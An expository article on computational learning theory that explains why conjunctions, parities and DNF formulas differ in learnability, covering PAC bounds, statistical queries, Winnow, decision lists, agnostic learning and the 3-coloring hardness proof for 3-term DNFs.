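# Learnability of Boolean function classes: why conjunctions, parities and DNF formulas differ in difficulty

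## What it means to learn a class of Boolean functions

A Boolean function takes n inputs, each of them 0 or 1, and returns 0 or 1. For example, a Boolean function could take a checklist of a mushroom's features, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and return whether the mushroom is edible. Computational learning theory, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies how an algorithm can find such a function, or one close to it, from examples, which are inputs labeled with the function's value. The only information available at the start is that the function belongs to some class, such as all the functions that formulas of a certain shape can express. How learnable the class is depends on how many examples and how much computing time the algorithm needs.

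Classes that look about equally simple can differ greatly in how hard they are to learn. An algorithm can learn conjunctions ("the cap is brown and the stem is not hollow") quickly, even when many of the labels are randomly wrong. Parities, which depend on whether a count is odd or even, are just as quick to learn from correct labels, but every known method becomes much slower when a fixed share of the labels is randomly wrong. DNF formulas join conjunctions with "or", and nobody has a fast general method for learning them, even from perfect data.

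### The functions

A literal is a variable, such as x₁, or its negation, ¬x₁, which equals 1 exactly when x₁ is 0. A conjunction is an AND of literals. The conjunction x₁ ∧ ¬x₃ equals 1 when x₁ is 1 and x₃ is 0, whatever the other variables are.

A formula in disjunctive normal form, or DNF formula, is an OR of conjunctions, called terms. An example is (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (¬x₃ ∧ x₄ ∧ x₅). Its size, the number of terms, is 2, and its width, the most literals in any term, is 3. A formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) is an AND of clauses, where each clause is an OR of literals, as in (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (x₃ ∨ x₄). The negation of a DNF formula is a CNF formula with one clause per term, so an algorithm for one kind usually gives an algorithm for the other.

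Two similar names need keeping apart. A k-DNF has terms of at most k literals each, and there may be any number of them; a k-CNF has the same limit on its clauses. A k-term DNF has at most k terms, each as long as one likes. (Usage varies. Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz (2010), in *The computational complexity of learning*, write "3-DNF" for a formula with three terms.)

A parity has a hidden set of variables and equals 1 when an odd number of them equal 1. The parity of x₁, x₂ and x₄ is 1 when only x₂ is 1, and 0 when only x₂ and x₄ are 1. Flipping any variable in the set flips the value. Therefore, if all inputs are equally likely, someone who knows all but one of the variables in the set has no better than an even chance of guessing the parity. Parities also require large DNF formulas. A parity of three variables takes four terms, and a parity of k variables takes 2^(k−1).

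### Probably approximately correct learning

The standard definition of learning goes back to Valiant (1984), who wanted to treat learning as a computation with a limited number of steps in *A Theory of the Learnable*. In the version given in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025), the target function f belongs to a class C that the learner knows, and inputs come from a probability distribution D about which the learner knows nothing. Each example is a pair (x, f(x)), with a fresh x drawn from D. After m examples, the learner outputs a hypothesis h. The error of h is the probability that h(x) differs from f(x) on a new x from D.

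An algorithm is a probably approximately correct (PAC) learner for C if, for every f in C, every distribution D and every ε and δ between 0 and 1, its hypothesis has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

Both allowances are necessary. δ covers the chance that the sample is wholly unrepresentative, and ε allows for mistakes on inputs that almost never occur, which even a good sample will miss. The definition also assumes that learning and testing use the same distribution, which may not hold in practice. Servedio gives the example of an animal that has learned in the savannah which plants are good to eat, and whose knowledge may be worthless in a rain forest.

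Valiant's own version was stricter in some ways. The learner received only positive examples, those with label 1, though it could sometimes also query an oracle. Its hypothesis had to output 0 wherever the target did.

### How many examples are enough

For a finite class there is a short argument that bounds the number of examples. Suppose the learner always outputs some member of C that agrees with all the examples it has seen; at least one exists, namely f. Call a function in C bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad function agrees with a single random example with probability less than 1 − ε, and with m independent ones with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |C| bad functions. So the probability that even one of them survives all m examples is at most |C| · e^(−εm). This is no more than δ as soon as

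m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|C| + ln(1/δ)).

The distribution D has dropped out of the calculation, and the size of the class enters only through its logarithm.

With n = 100 variables, there are 3^100 conjunctions, because each variable can appear plain, appear negated or be absent. If ε = δ = 0.05, then ln|C| is about 109.9 and ln(1/δ) is about 3.0, so (ln|C| + ln(1/δ))/ε is 2,258 after rounding up. Garivier (2019), in *Machine Learning 7*, also counts the function that is always 0, which does not visibly change the result. There are 2^100 parities, one for each subset of the variables. A DNF formula with ten terms is a choice of ten conjunctions, so there are at most 3^1000 such functions.

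| Class, n = 100 | Functions in the class | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Parities | 2^100 | 1,447 |
| Conjunctions | 3^100 | 2,258 |
| 10-term DNFs | at most 3^1000 | 22,033 |
| 100-term DNFs | at most 3^10,000 | 219,783 |

These numbers are small compared with the 2^100 possible inputs, but only because C is a restricted class. There are 2^(2^100) Boolean functions of 100 variables, and if C contained all of them, the formula would give about 10^31 examples.

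This formula gives a number of examples that is sufficient but may not be necessary, so the smaller count for parities doesn't show that they need fewer examples than conjunctions. Theorists measure the necessary number using the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions from the class can produce every possible pattern of labels. For given ε and δ, this dimension determines the number of examples needed up to constant factors. For parities it is n. For conjunctions it is at least n, because they can produce every pattern of labels on the n inputs with a single 0. To label some of these inputs 0 and the rest 1, take the AND of the variables that are 0 in the first group. The dimension is also at most 1.6n, because 3^n functions cannot produce more than 3^n patterns. The two classes therefore need about the same amount of data, and even DNFs with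 many terms need only a moderate amount, so the large differences in difficulty between classes come from the computation.

### What counts as efficient

The argument above assumes that the learner can find a function that fits the examples. It can always try every member of the class in turn, but there are about 10^30 parities of 100 variables, and a machine that checks a billion of them a second would need about 40 trillion years. Much faster methods are known for parities and conjunctions, but no known method is nearly fast enough for large DNF formulas.

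A learner is efficient if its running time is at most polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ and, where the class contains formulas of different sizes, in the size of the target. This standard is generous, since a running time of n^10 is polynomial but already infeasible at n = 100. However, it excludes exhaustive search and does not depend on the details of the machine.

The definition must also require that the hypothesis can be evaluated on a new input in polynomial time. Otherwise, as Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz explain, a learner could finish immediately by storing its examples and leave the whole search until it has to make a prediction.

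In practice, questions about learnability nearly always concern n and the size of the target, because ε and δ are easier to handle. A learner that succeeds only some of the time can run repeatedly and test its hypotheses on fresh examples, and the number of runs grows only with log(1/δ). Improving accuracy takes a more ingenious technique called boosting, which turns any efficient algorithm that does slightly better than guessing under every distribution into one with error as small as desired. Boosting reruns the algorithm on altered distributions that put more weight on the inputs it has been getting wrong, so it does not directly help an algorithm that works under only one distribution.

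### Choices that change the answer

The definition so far is distribution-free, meaning that the learner must succeed whatever D is. Many results require success only under the uniform distribution, where all 2^n inputs are equally likely. A term with 20 literals then equals 1 on about one input in a million, so a learner can ignore it with almost no increase in error, but under an arbitrary distribution the same term may account for half of the positive examples.

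Definitions of learning also differ in what the learner may output. A proper learner must output a member of C, while an improper learner may output any hypothesis that is quick to evaluate. Three-term DNFs can be learned in polynomial time by an improper learner but, under a standard assumption, not by a proper one. A proof that improper learning is hard is therefore a much stronger result than a proof that only proper learning is hard.

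Besides seeing random examples, a learner may be able to make membership queries, which request the target's value at an input of the learner's choosing. Angluin studied these and several other kinds of query in *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988). Suppose the target is a junta, a function that depends on just a few of its variables, here a few out of 1,000, and the learner has found two inputs on which it takes different values. The learner builds a third input halfway between them, by copying half of the differences from one to the other, and queries it. The result must differ from the value at one of the two original inputs, so the learner keeps that pair and halves the differences again. About ten queries isolate a variable that matters. With random examples alone, and an arbitrary distribution, nobody knows how to find the relevant variables substantially faster than by trying all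 small sets of variables.

Finally, labels may be wrong. In the model from *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988), each label is flipped independently with probability η below one half. The learner must still find a hypothesis close to the true target, but its running time may grow polynomially in 1/(1 − 2η), since at η = 1/2 the labels carry no information. Agnostic learning does not assume a target function. The examples come from any distribution over pairs of inputs and labels, and the learner must get within ε of the error of the best function in C, even though that function may fit the examples poorly. This is much harder. Servedio reports that an efficient agnostic learner for conjunctions alone would yield an efficient PAC learner for DNF formulas.

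### Statistical queries

Random noise can make an algorithm fail if it rules out a possibility based on a single example, because that example may be wrong. An algorithm that relies on averages over many examples should tolerate noise better. *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) made this intuition precise by denying the learner access to individual examples.

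A statistical query (SQ) consists of a function φ(x, y) of an input and its label, with values 0 and 1, and a tolerance τ. The reply may be any number within τ of the average of φ(x, f(x)) over the distribution D, including the least helpful one. An efficient SQ learner makes polynomially many queries, each with a φ that is quick to compute and a τ of at least one over a polynomial. The definition has no δ because replies are always within tolerance, so the learner cannot fail because of an unlucky sample.

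Anyone with ordinary examples can answer such queries by averaging φ over a large sample. For one query with τ = 0.01, about 18,500 examples give an answer within this tolerance with probability 95%. So a PAC learner can efficiently learn any class that an SQ learner can.

It is less obvious that the same holds when the labels are noisy. Kearns and Vazirani's *Learning in the Presence of Noise* (1994) derives it by dividing the inputs into two groups. On some inputs φ(x, 0) equals φ(x, 1), so the label is irrelevant and a wrong one does no harm. On the others φ changes with the label. Let p be the probability of an input of this second kind, and q the probability that φ equals 1 on such an input with its correct label. With noisy labels the learner sees φ = 1 there either because φ is truly 1 and the label is right, or because φ is truly 0 and the label is wrong. The frequency it observes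 is

q′ = (1 − η)q + η(1 − q) = η + (1 − 2η)q,

and therefore q = (q′ − η)/(1 − 2η). The correct answer to the query is p times this q, plus the contribution of the first group, and the learner can estimate every quantity in it from noisy data.

The query "x₁ is 0 and the label is 1" is useful for learning conjunctions because its true average is 0 whenever x₁ is in the target. The label affects the query's value only on inputs with x₁ = 0. Suppose these are half of all inputs and the noise rate η is 0.2. If the learner finds the label 1 on 20% of them, it computes the true fraction of positive labels as (0.2 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0, so all those positive labels were noise. If it finds the label 1 on 38%, the true fraction is 0.18/0.6 = 0.3, and the answer to the query is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

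Dividing by 1 − 2η magnifies the sampling error, so the number of examples has to grow by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 2.8 at η = 0.2 and 100 at η = 0.45. If the learner does not know η, it can run the procedure for a range of guesses and keep the hypothesis that disagrees least with fresh noisy labels. Under this kind of noise, that hypothesis also has the smallest true error. The argument depends on the noise being random, so it does not apply to the arbitrary labels of the agnostic model.

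### Why claims of hardness need assumptions

A class can be shown to be easy to learn by giving an efficient algorithm, but showing that it is hard requires ruling out every efficient algorithm. For the classes of interest here, no one can do this without unproven assumptions. Such a proof would also show that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are not easy to solve. Checking that a formula fits a list of examples is easy. If P equalled NP, finding a formula that fits would be easy too, and by the bound on examples every class of reasonably small formulas would be efficiently learnable.

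Hardness results take the form "if this problem is hard, then so is learning that class". For proper learners, the assumption is usually about as weak as possible, close to P ≠ NP. Results for improper learners need a stronger assumption, typically that some problem is hard on random instances and not only in the worst case. Cryptography needs the same kind of assumption, a connection Valiant saw in 1984. If a cipher is secure against an attacker who can have messages of his choice encrypted, then no efficient algorithm can learn the encryption function, because the attacker could use that algorithm to break the cipher.

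The SQ model is an exception, because lower bounds there can be proved without any assumption. Each reply conveys so little that one can calculate the maximum number of candidate functions it can eliminate, and so bound the number of queries needed, however much the learner computes between them. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) surveys such bounds, including Kearns's proof that no efficient SQ learner exists for parities. These bounds apply only to SQ learners, and another kind of algorithm can learn parities.

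Valiant could learn k-CNFs from positive examples alone, and monotone DNFs, which have no negated variables, with the help of membership queries. He left open whether examples alone suffice for monotone DNFs, adding that a positive answer "would be especially significant". In the distribution-free setting, restricting DNFs to monotone ones doesn't make learning substantially easier. Any DNF formula over n variables can be made monotone over 2n variables by replacing each negated literal with a new variable that always takes the opposite value of the original. A learner for monotone DNFs that works under every distribution must also work on these paired variables, so it could learn DNF formulas in general. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for DNF formulas of polynomial size. The latest reason to think that none exists is a proof in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees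 from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, 2026), which assumes that noisy linear equations are hard to solve.

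## Conjunctions and formulas with short terms or clauses

Conjunctions are easy to learn because a learner can decide separately whether to include each literal. The same method extends to CNF formulas with short clauses and DNF formulas with short terms, and it can be adapted to tolerate random errors in the labels. The method fails when no conjunction fits the data exactly and the errors follow no known pattern.

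### The elimination algorithm

The standard algorithm for learning conjunctions goes back to Valiant. The learner starts with the conjunction of all 2n literals, x₁ ∧ ¬x₁ ∧ … ∧ xₙ ∧ ¬xₙ, which always equals 0. For each positive example, it deletes every literal that is false on that example. The target equals 1 on that example, so it cannot contain any of those literals. The learner ignores negative examples, and its hypothesis is the conjunction of the literals that remain.

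Suppose there are four variables and the target is x₁ ∧ ¬x₃. The string 1101 stands for x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0 and x₄ = 1.

| Positive example | Literals deleted | Literals left |
|---|---|---|
| 1101 | ¬x₁, ¬x₂, x₃, ¬x₄ | x₁, x₂, ¬x₃, x₄ |
| 1001 | x₂ | x₁, ¬x₃, x₄ |
| 1000 | x₄ | x₁, ¬x₃ |

These three examples happen to identify the target exactly. After two of them, the hypothesis would have been x₁ ∧ ¬x₃ ∧ x₄, which equals 0 on the inputs 1000 and 1100, where the target equals 1.

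The algorithm can err only by outputting 0 where the target is 1. Every literal in the target is true on every positive example, so the learner never deletes it. The hypothesis therefore contains all the target's literals and possibly some extra ones, so wherever it equals 1, the target does too. This means the hypothesis fits the negative examples, even though the learner never looked at them. It also fits the positive examples, because the learner has deleted every literal that is false on any of them. Since the hypothesis is a conjunction that agrees with the whole sample, the bound from counting conjunctions applies, and 2,258 examples are enough for n = 100 and ε = δ = 0.05. Garivier notes that the running time is proportional to n times the number of examples.

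Another way to bound the number of examples shows more clearly why the problem is easy. For each literal, let p be the probability that a random example is positive and makes the literal false. For literals in the target, p is 0. A surplus literal causes an error only on examples of this kind, so the error of the hypothesis is at most the sum of p over the surplus literals that remain. If each of these has p ≤ ε/2n, the total is at most ε. A literal with a larger p survives m examples with probability at most e^(−εm/2n), and there are at most 2n such literals, so it is enough to take

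m ≥ (2n/ε)(ln(2n) + ln(1/δ)).

For n = 100 this gives about 33,000 examples, which is worse than the counting bound. But the argument doesn't involve combinations of literals. The learner finds a good conjunction among the 3^100 possible ones with 200 separate tests, one for each literal.

A mirror-image algorithm learns disjunctions by starting with the OR of all 2n literals and deleting those that are true on a negative example.

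### Surviving random label noise

A single wrong label can make the elimination algorithm fail. In the example above, if the input 0010 arrives with the label 1 instead of 0, the learner permanently deletes both x₁ and ¬x₃. Angluin and Laird gave a learner for conjunctions that tolerates random noise, and the statistical query model provides a simple noise-tolerant learner.

For each literal, the SQ learner queries the probability p that the literal is false and the label is 1, with tolerance τ = ε/(4n). It keeps the literal if the reply is at most τ. Literals in the target have p = 0, so the learner keeps all of them. Any other literal it keeps has p ≤ 2τ. There are at most 2n literals, so the error is at most 2n · 2τ = ε.

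These 2n queries are each quick to compute, and their tolerance shrinks only in proportion to ε/n, so by Kearns's general result a learner can answer them from labels that are wrong at random at any rate below one half. This takes much more data than elimination. For n = 100 and ε = 0.05, the tolerance is 0.000125, and by the usual bound on sampling error, answering all 200 queries requires nearly 300 million examples, even before allowing for noise. The number is still polynomial, since it grows roughly as (n/ε)².

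### Conjunctions as weighted votes

A halfspace is a function that gives each variable a weight, which may be negative, adds up the weights of the variables that equal 1, and returns 1 if the total reaches a threshold. Every conjunction is a halfspace. For example, x₁ ∧ ¬x₃ equals 1 exactly when x₁ − x₃ ≥ 1. In general, a conjunction of k literals equals 1 exactly when the number of true literals is at least k, and a disjunction equals 1 exactly when that number is at least 1.

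Halfspaces are also efficiently learnable, because each labeled example gives a linear inequality in the unknown weights, and linear programming can find weights that fit. However, conjunctions often involve only a few of the available variables, and an algorithm called Winnow exploits this. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) introduced Winnow for a setting in which the learner predicts each example's label before the label is revealed and aims to make few mistakes in total on any sequence of examples.

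The basic version learns a disjunction of k variables out of n, without negations. Every variable starts with weight 1. The learner predicts 1 if the weights of the variables that equal 1 add up to more than n/2, and it changes the weights only after a mistake:

- If it predicted 0 and the label is 1, it doubles the weight of every variable that equals 1 in the example.
- If it predicted 1 and the label is 0, it sets the weight of every such variable to 0.

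The learner makes at most 2k log₂ n + 2 mistakes. It never sets the weights of the k target variables to 0, because those variables all equal 0 whenever the label is 0. Each doubling step doubles the weight of at least one target variable, since at least one equals 1 whenever the label is 1. A weight is at most n/2 when the learner doubles it, because otherwise the prediction would already have been 1. So no weight exceeds n, each of the k weights doubles at most log₂ n times, and there are at most k log₂ n doubling steps. The total weight starts at n and never becomes negative. Each doubling step adds at most n/2 to it, and each step that sets weights to 0 removes at least n/2, so the steps that set weights to 0 can outnumber the doubling steps by at most 2.

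Winnow can also learn conjunctions if the learner treats all 2n literals as variables and swaps the labels, because the negation of a conjunction is a disjunction of the opposite literals. For a conjunction of five literals, it makes at most 111 mistakes with 1,000 variables and at most 211 with a million. The elimination algorithm, also run online, can make up to n + 1 mistakes, because the first mistake deletes n literals and each later one may delete only one.

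Littlestone also proved that no algorithm, however slow, can guarantee fewer than about k log₂(n/k) mistakes on disjunctions of k variables. Winnow's mistake bound is therefore within a small constant factor of the best possible when k is much smaller than n.

A bound on mistakes also gives a PAC learner. The learner keeps each hypothesis until it makes a mistake, and stops when one has correctly predicted a long enough run of random examples. With a million variables, five literals and ε = δ = 0.05, a run of 168 correct predictions is long enough, and the learner needs fewer than 36,000 examples in all. The counting bound for all conjunctions over a million variables is about 22 million examples.

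### Short clauses and short terms

A k-CNF is a conjunction of clauses with at most k literals each, so the elimination algorithm for conjunctions can learn it. The learner treats every such clause as a new variable and computes its value on each example. It starts with the AND of all these clauses and deletes those that are false on a positive example.

The new variables depend on one another. If the clause x₁ ∨ x₂ is 0, for instance, then so is the clause x₁. The elimination algorithm still works because it works under every distribution. An algorithm that required independent variables could not be reused here.

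To learn a k-DNF, the learner swaps the labels, learns the negation of the target as a k-CNF, and negates the result. This amounts to starting with the OR of all terms of at most k literals and deleting those that are true on a negative example. Expansion also works for k-term DNFs, since each can be rewritten as a k-CNF.

The drawback is the number of new variables. The table lists this number for n = 100, excluding clauses that repeat a variable, and the number of examples that is sufficient for ε = δ = 0.05 by the counting bound.

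| k | Clauses of at most k literals | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 277,319 |
| 3 | 1,313,600 | about 18 million |
| 5 | 2,473,253,840 | about 34 billion |

Servedio gives a general bound of (2n)^k new variables, so the running time is n^O(k). This is polynomial for any fixed k but already impractical for k = 5, and it stops being polynomial once k grows with n.

No algorithm can avoid this requirement for k-CNFs and k-DNFs in general, because learning them takes that much data. Consider the inputs with exactly five 1s among 100 variables, of which there are about 75 million. For each of these inputs, the AND of the five variables set to 1 is a term that equals 1 on that input and on none of the others. A 5-DNF can therefore label these inputs in any way. If they are equally likely, a learner that has seen the labels of half of them can only guess the rest.

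However, that argument uses formulas with millions of terms. If the target has few terms, Winnow needs much less data, because its mistake bound grows only logarithmically with the number of variables. For a 3-DNF with ten terms over 100 variables, Winnow on the expanded variables makes at most 408 mistakes. It still has to maintain 1.3 million weights, so the computation per prediction does not fall.

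### Decision lists

Rivest (1987) showed in *Learning Decision Lists* that k-decision lists, a class that contains both k-CNFs and k-DNFs, are efficiently learnable for fixed k. A k-decision list is a sequence of rules of the form "if this term is true, output this value", where each term has at most k literals. The first rule whose term is true determines the output, and if no term is true, the list outputs a default value. For example, "if ¬x₃ then 1, else if x₂ then 0, else 1" is a 1-decision list.

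A k-DNF can be written as a decision list with one rule per term, which outputs 1 if the term is true, and a default output of 0. A k-CNF can be written as a decision list with one rule per clause, which outputs 0 if the clause is false, and a default output of 1. The condition in each k-CNF rule is also a term of at most k literals, because a clause is false exactly when all its literals are false.

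Rivest's algorithm is greedy. It looks for a term that at least one remaining example satisfies, where all the remaining examples that satisfy it have the same label. It adds a rule with that term and label, removes the examples the rule covers, and repeats. When all the remaining examples have the same label, that label becomes the default.

A greedy choice cannot lead to a dead end here if some k-decision list fits all the examples. At any step, consider the first rule in that list whose term is true on a remaining example. No earlier rule applies to any remaining example, so all the remaining examples that make this term true have the label the rule gives, and the algorithm can choose the term next. If no rule in the list applies to any remaining example, they all have the default label and the algorithm is finished. The list it produces may differ from the original in its rules and their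 order, but it fits the sample. The number of k-decision lists is small enough for the counting bound to give a polynomial number of examples.

This version of the algorithm requires exact agreement with the examples, so label noise can make it fail, as it can with elimination. But a 1-decision list is also a halfspace whose weights shrink quickly from each rule to the next, and halfspaces have efficient learners that tolerate random label noise. Expansion extends this result to k-decision lists for larger k.

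### When no conjunction fits

In agnostic learning, even the best conjunction may be wrong on some examples, so testing each literal separately no longer works. With correct labels, the target's literals are never false on a positive example. The learner can therefore keep every literal that is true on all the positive examples it has seen, whether or not the literal is useful. In the agnostic setting, even the literals of the best conjunction may be false on some positive examples. Keeping such a literal can cause errors on those examples, so it is worthwhile only if the literal makes the hypothesis 0 on enough negative examples. But one false literal is enough to make the hypothesis 0 on an example, so the benefit of each literal depends on which others the learner keeps, and the learner has to find a good combination.

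Finding the conjunction that agrees with the most examples is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would prove P = NP. A series of papers showed that even a rough approximation is NP-hard, and *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) extended this to learners that may output any halfspace. For every constant ε > 0, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that agrees with a fraction 1/2 + ε of the examples, even when some conjunction agrees with a fraction 1 − ε. One of the two constant functions always agrees with at least half of the examples, so the theorem rules out any real improvement on a trivial answer.

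The proof starts from Label Cover, an NP-hard problem in which each point of a network must be given one of R labels so that as many constraints between connected points as possible hold. Feldman and colleagues represent each point by a block of R Boolean variables. A labeling then picks one variable from each block, and the OR of these variables is a disjunction. Negation turns the result into one about conjunctions. They construct the examples so that a labeling that satisfies nearly all the constraints gives a disjunction that fits nearly all the examples. For each constraint, the positive and negative examples come from two distributions under which any product of up to four variables has the same average. A halfspace that spreads its weight over many variables can barely tell the two apart, because its weighted sum has almost the same distribution on both. Any halfspace that does tell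 them apart must therefore put most of its weight on a few variables, which can be used to find labels that satisfy a fair share of the constraints.

Random noise is much easier to handle. An efficient algorithm can still find a conjunction close to the target when 40% of the labels are wrong at random. But if 1% are wrong in an unfavorable pattern, then unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a halfspace that is right on even 51% of the examples. This limit applies to Winnow, the perceptron and support vector machines, since they all output halfspaces.

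### Learners that output other hypotheses

The theorem does not apply to learners that output something other than a halfspace. Kalai and colleagues gave the first such algorithm for conjunctions that is faster than exhaustive search. It runs in time 2^Õ(√n) for constant ε, where the tilde hides powers of log n. If some polynomial of degree d is within ε of the conjunction on every input, the learner can treat each product of at most d variables as a new variable, use linear programming to find the polynomial with the smallest average distance from the labels, and apply a suitable threshold to get a 0–1 hypothesis. This takes time n^O(d).

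A polynomial of degree about √n can approximate a conjunction of n literals on all inputs, and no polynomial of much lower degree can. A conjunction depends only on how many of its literals are true, so it is enough to find a polynomial in one variable that is close to 0 at 0, 1, …, n − 1 and equals 1 at n. Chebyshev polynomials stay between −1 and 1 on an interval and grow rapidly just outside it. If the interval is scaled to end at n − 1, a Chebyshev polynomial of degree proportional to √n · log(1/ε) is at least 1/ε at n. Dividing it by its value at n gives a polynomial that equals 1 there and is within ε of 0 at the other points.

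In 2025, two groups reduced the exponent from about n^(1/2) to about n^(1/3) by approximating the conjunction on only some of the inputs. The algorithm in Chen, Patel and Servedio (2025), *A Mysterious Connection Between Tolerant Junta Testing and Agnostically Learning Conjunctions*, runs in time

2^(n^(1/3) · polylog(n, 1/ε)),

where polylog stands for a polynomial in the logarithms of n and 1/ε. It repeats the following steps many times and keeps the hypothesis that does best on fresh examples:

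1. Draw n^(1/3) examples, and continue only if all their labels are 1. The hope is that the best conjunction also equals 1 on all of them. If so, its literals involve only variables that have the same value in every one of these examples.
2. Call an input close if it differs from the examples on at most n^(2/3) of those constant variables. Predict 0 on every input that is not close.
3. On close inputs, at most n^(2/3) literals of the best conjunction are false. A polynomial now has to handle a much shorter range of values, so a degree of about √(n^(2/3)) = n^(1/3) is enough. Fit it by linear programming as before.

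Step 2 could go wrong if many of the positive examples that the best conjunction gets right are not close. If more than a fraction ε of them are not close, then another random example of this kind has at least an ε chance of not being close. Adding such an example to the sample removes more than n^(2/3) variables from those that are constant across the sample, which can happen at most n^(1/3) times before the variables run out. A round therefore succeeds with probability at least about ε^(2n^(1/3)), where the factor of 2 allows for the chance that the best conjunction and the labels all equal 1 in step 1. So (1/ε)^O(n^(1/3)) rounds are enough.

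Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2025), in *Faster Algorithms for Agnostically Learning Disjunctions and their Implications*, independently reached the same exponent. In their analysis, it comes from a trade-off between guessing and fitting. If r is the number of variables on which a close input may differ, the guessing takes about (1/ε)^(n/r) attempts and the fitting takes about n^√r steps. Increasing r reduces the number of attempts but increases the number of fitting steps, and the exponents n/r and √r are equal when r = n^(2/3).

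They also give a version that uses only statistical queries. Earlier work had shown that about 2^√n is the best possible for learners that can only query how well functions of their choice agree with the labels. General statistical queries can also concern the inputs alone, and the new algorithm shows that this extra power makes a large difference. Nobody knows whether n^(1/3) is the best possible exponent. According to Diakonikolas and colleagues, the strongest lower bound for SQ learners is only quasi-polynomial, meaning its exponent is a power of log n.

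An agnostic learner for conjunctions can also be used to learn DNF formulas. Suppose the target is a DNF with s terms and half of the examples are positive. Some term equals 1 on at least a fraction 1/s of the positive examples and on none of the negative ones, so that term alone has error at most 1/2 − 1/(2s). The agnostic learner can find a hypothesis nearly as good, and boosting turns this small advantage over random guessing into high accuracy. Chen and colleagues point out that their algorithm, used this way, essentially matches the fastest known one for DNF formulas, so an agnostic learner with a substantially smaller exponent would improve on it.

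The problem is far easier under the uniform distribution. Long conjunctions almost never equal 1 on uniformly random inputs, so the learner only has to try the constant function 0 and every conjunction of at most log₂(1/ε) literals, which takes time n^O(log(1/ε)). For n = 100 and ε = 0.05, that is about 64 million functions. *Agnostic Learning of Disjunctions on Symmetric Distributions* (2014) achieves the same bound whenever the probability of an input depends only on how many 1s it contains. Even under the uniform distribution, a substantially better dependence on ε would give a faster algorithm for learning sparse parities from noisy labels.

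## DNF formulas with few terms

A conjunction is a DNF formula with one term, and elimination finds one that fits the data. With two or more terms, the difficulty depends on what the learner may output. Under an assumption close to P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm exists if the learner must output a DNF formula with as few terms as the target. Elimination on short clauses works if the learner may output a CNF formula instead and the number of terms is a small constant.

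### Three terms and three colors

In *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (1988), Pitt and Valiant proved the hardness result by turning a graph problem into a learning problem. A graph is a set of vertices, some of them joined in pairs by edges. A 3-coloring gives each vertex one of three colors so that no edge joins two vertices of the same color. Deciding whether a graph has a 3-coloring is NP-complete, which means that a coloring is easy to check and a fast algorithm for the problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

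The learning problem has one variable for each vertex and the following examples:

- For each vertex, there is a positive example with a 0 at that vertex and 1s everywhere else.
- For each edge, there is a negative example with 0s at its two ends and 1s everywhere else.

Some 3-term DNF fits all these examples if and only if the graph has a 3-coloring. Given a 3-coloring, the term for each color is the AND of all the variables whose vertices have a different color. For a triangle with vertex 1 red, vertex 2 blue and vertex 3 green, the red term is x₂ ∧ x₃.

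| Source of the example | Input | Label | Term that is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex 1 (red) | 011 | 1 | x₂ ∧ x₃ |
| Vertex 2 (blue) | 101 | 1 | x₁ ∧ x₃ |
| Vertex 3 (green) | 110 | 1 | x₁ ∧ x₂ |
| Edge 1–2 | 001 | 0 | none |
| Edge 1–3 | 010 | 0 | none |
| Edge 2–3 | 100 | 0 | none |

This construction works for any 3-coloring. The example for a red vertex has its only 0 at that vertex's variable, which the red term omits, so the red term is true. The example for an edge has 0s at the variables for both ends. At least one end is not red, so the red term contains that end's variable and is false. The blue and green terms are false for the same reason.

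A graph of four vertices that are all joined to one another has no 3-coloring. Its positive examples are 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110, and its negative examples are the six inputs with two 0s. No DNF formula with three terms fits these ten examples. With four positive examples and three terms, some term would have to be true on two of the positive examples, say 0111 and 1011. That term cannot contain x₁, x₂ or their negations, because x₁ and x₂ each take different values in the two examples. It can depend only on x₃ and x₄, which are 1 in both examples, so it must also be true on 0011, which is the negative example for the edge between vertices 1 and 2.

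Without that edge, the examples would not include 0011. Vertices 1 and 2 could then share a color, and the term x₃ ∧ x₄ would cover both.

The argument for four vertices also turns any 3-term DNF that fits the examples into a coloring. Each vertex gets the color of the first term that is true on its positive example. If two joined vertices got the same color, the term for that color would be true on the negative example for their edge, and the formula would not fit.

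### Using a learner to color a graph

Suppose someone had an efficient proper learner for 3-term DNFs. To color a graph with n vertices and m edges, they could list the graph's n + m examples, give the learner random draws from the list, and set ε slightly below 1/(n + m). Misclassifying even one example would add 1/(n + m) to the error, so a hypothesis with error at most ε must classify them all correctly. For a graph with 100 vertices and 300 edges, ε = 1/401 is small enough. The running time is still polynomial in n and m.

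If the graph has a 3-coloring, some 3-term DNF is a valid target, so with probability at least 1 − δ the learner outputs three terms that fit the list, and these give a coloring. If the graph has no 3-coloring, no three terms fit, so the learner either fails a check against the list or exceeds its time limit and is stopped. In both cases the procedure reports that there is no coloring. It can therefore err only by missing a coloring that exists, which happens with probability at most δ.

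RP is the class of problems that a fast randomized algorithm can solve with this kind of one-sided error. 3-coloring is NP-complete, so a proper learner for 3-term DNFs would imply NP = RP. The assumption NP ≠ RP is the counterpart of P ≠ NP for algorithms that, like learners, may use random numbers.

The labels in this proof are all correct and the target has no negated variables, so proper learning is hard even for monotone 3-term DNFs. But the proof uses specially constructed distributions, and Pitt and Valiant note that it doesn't rule out learning under more natural ones.

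Coloring ordinary graphs does not show that two terms are hard, because a 2-coloring is easy to find: the color of one vertex forces the colors of its neighbors, then of their neighbors, and so on. Pitt and Valiant instead used a version of the problem in which a constraint can involve more than two vertices and requires only that they not all have the same color. This version is NP-complete even with two colors. Each constraint becomes a negative example with 0s at all of its vertices, so proper learning is already hard for two terms.

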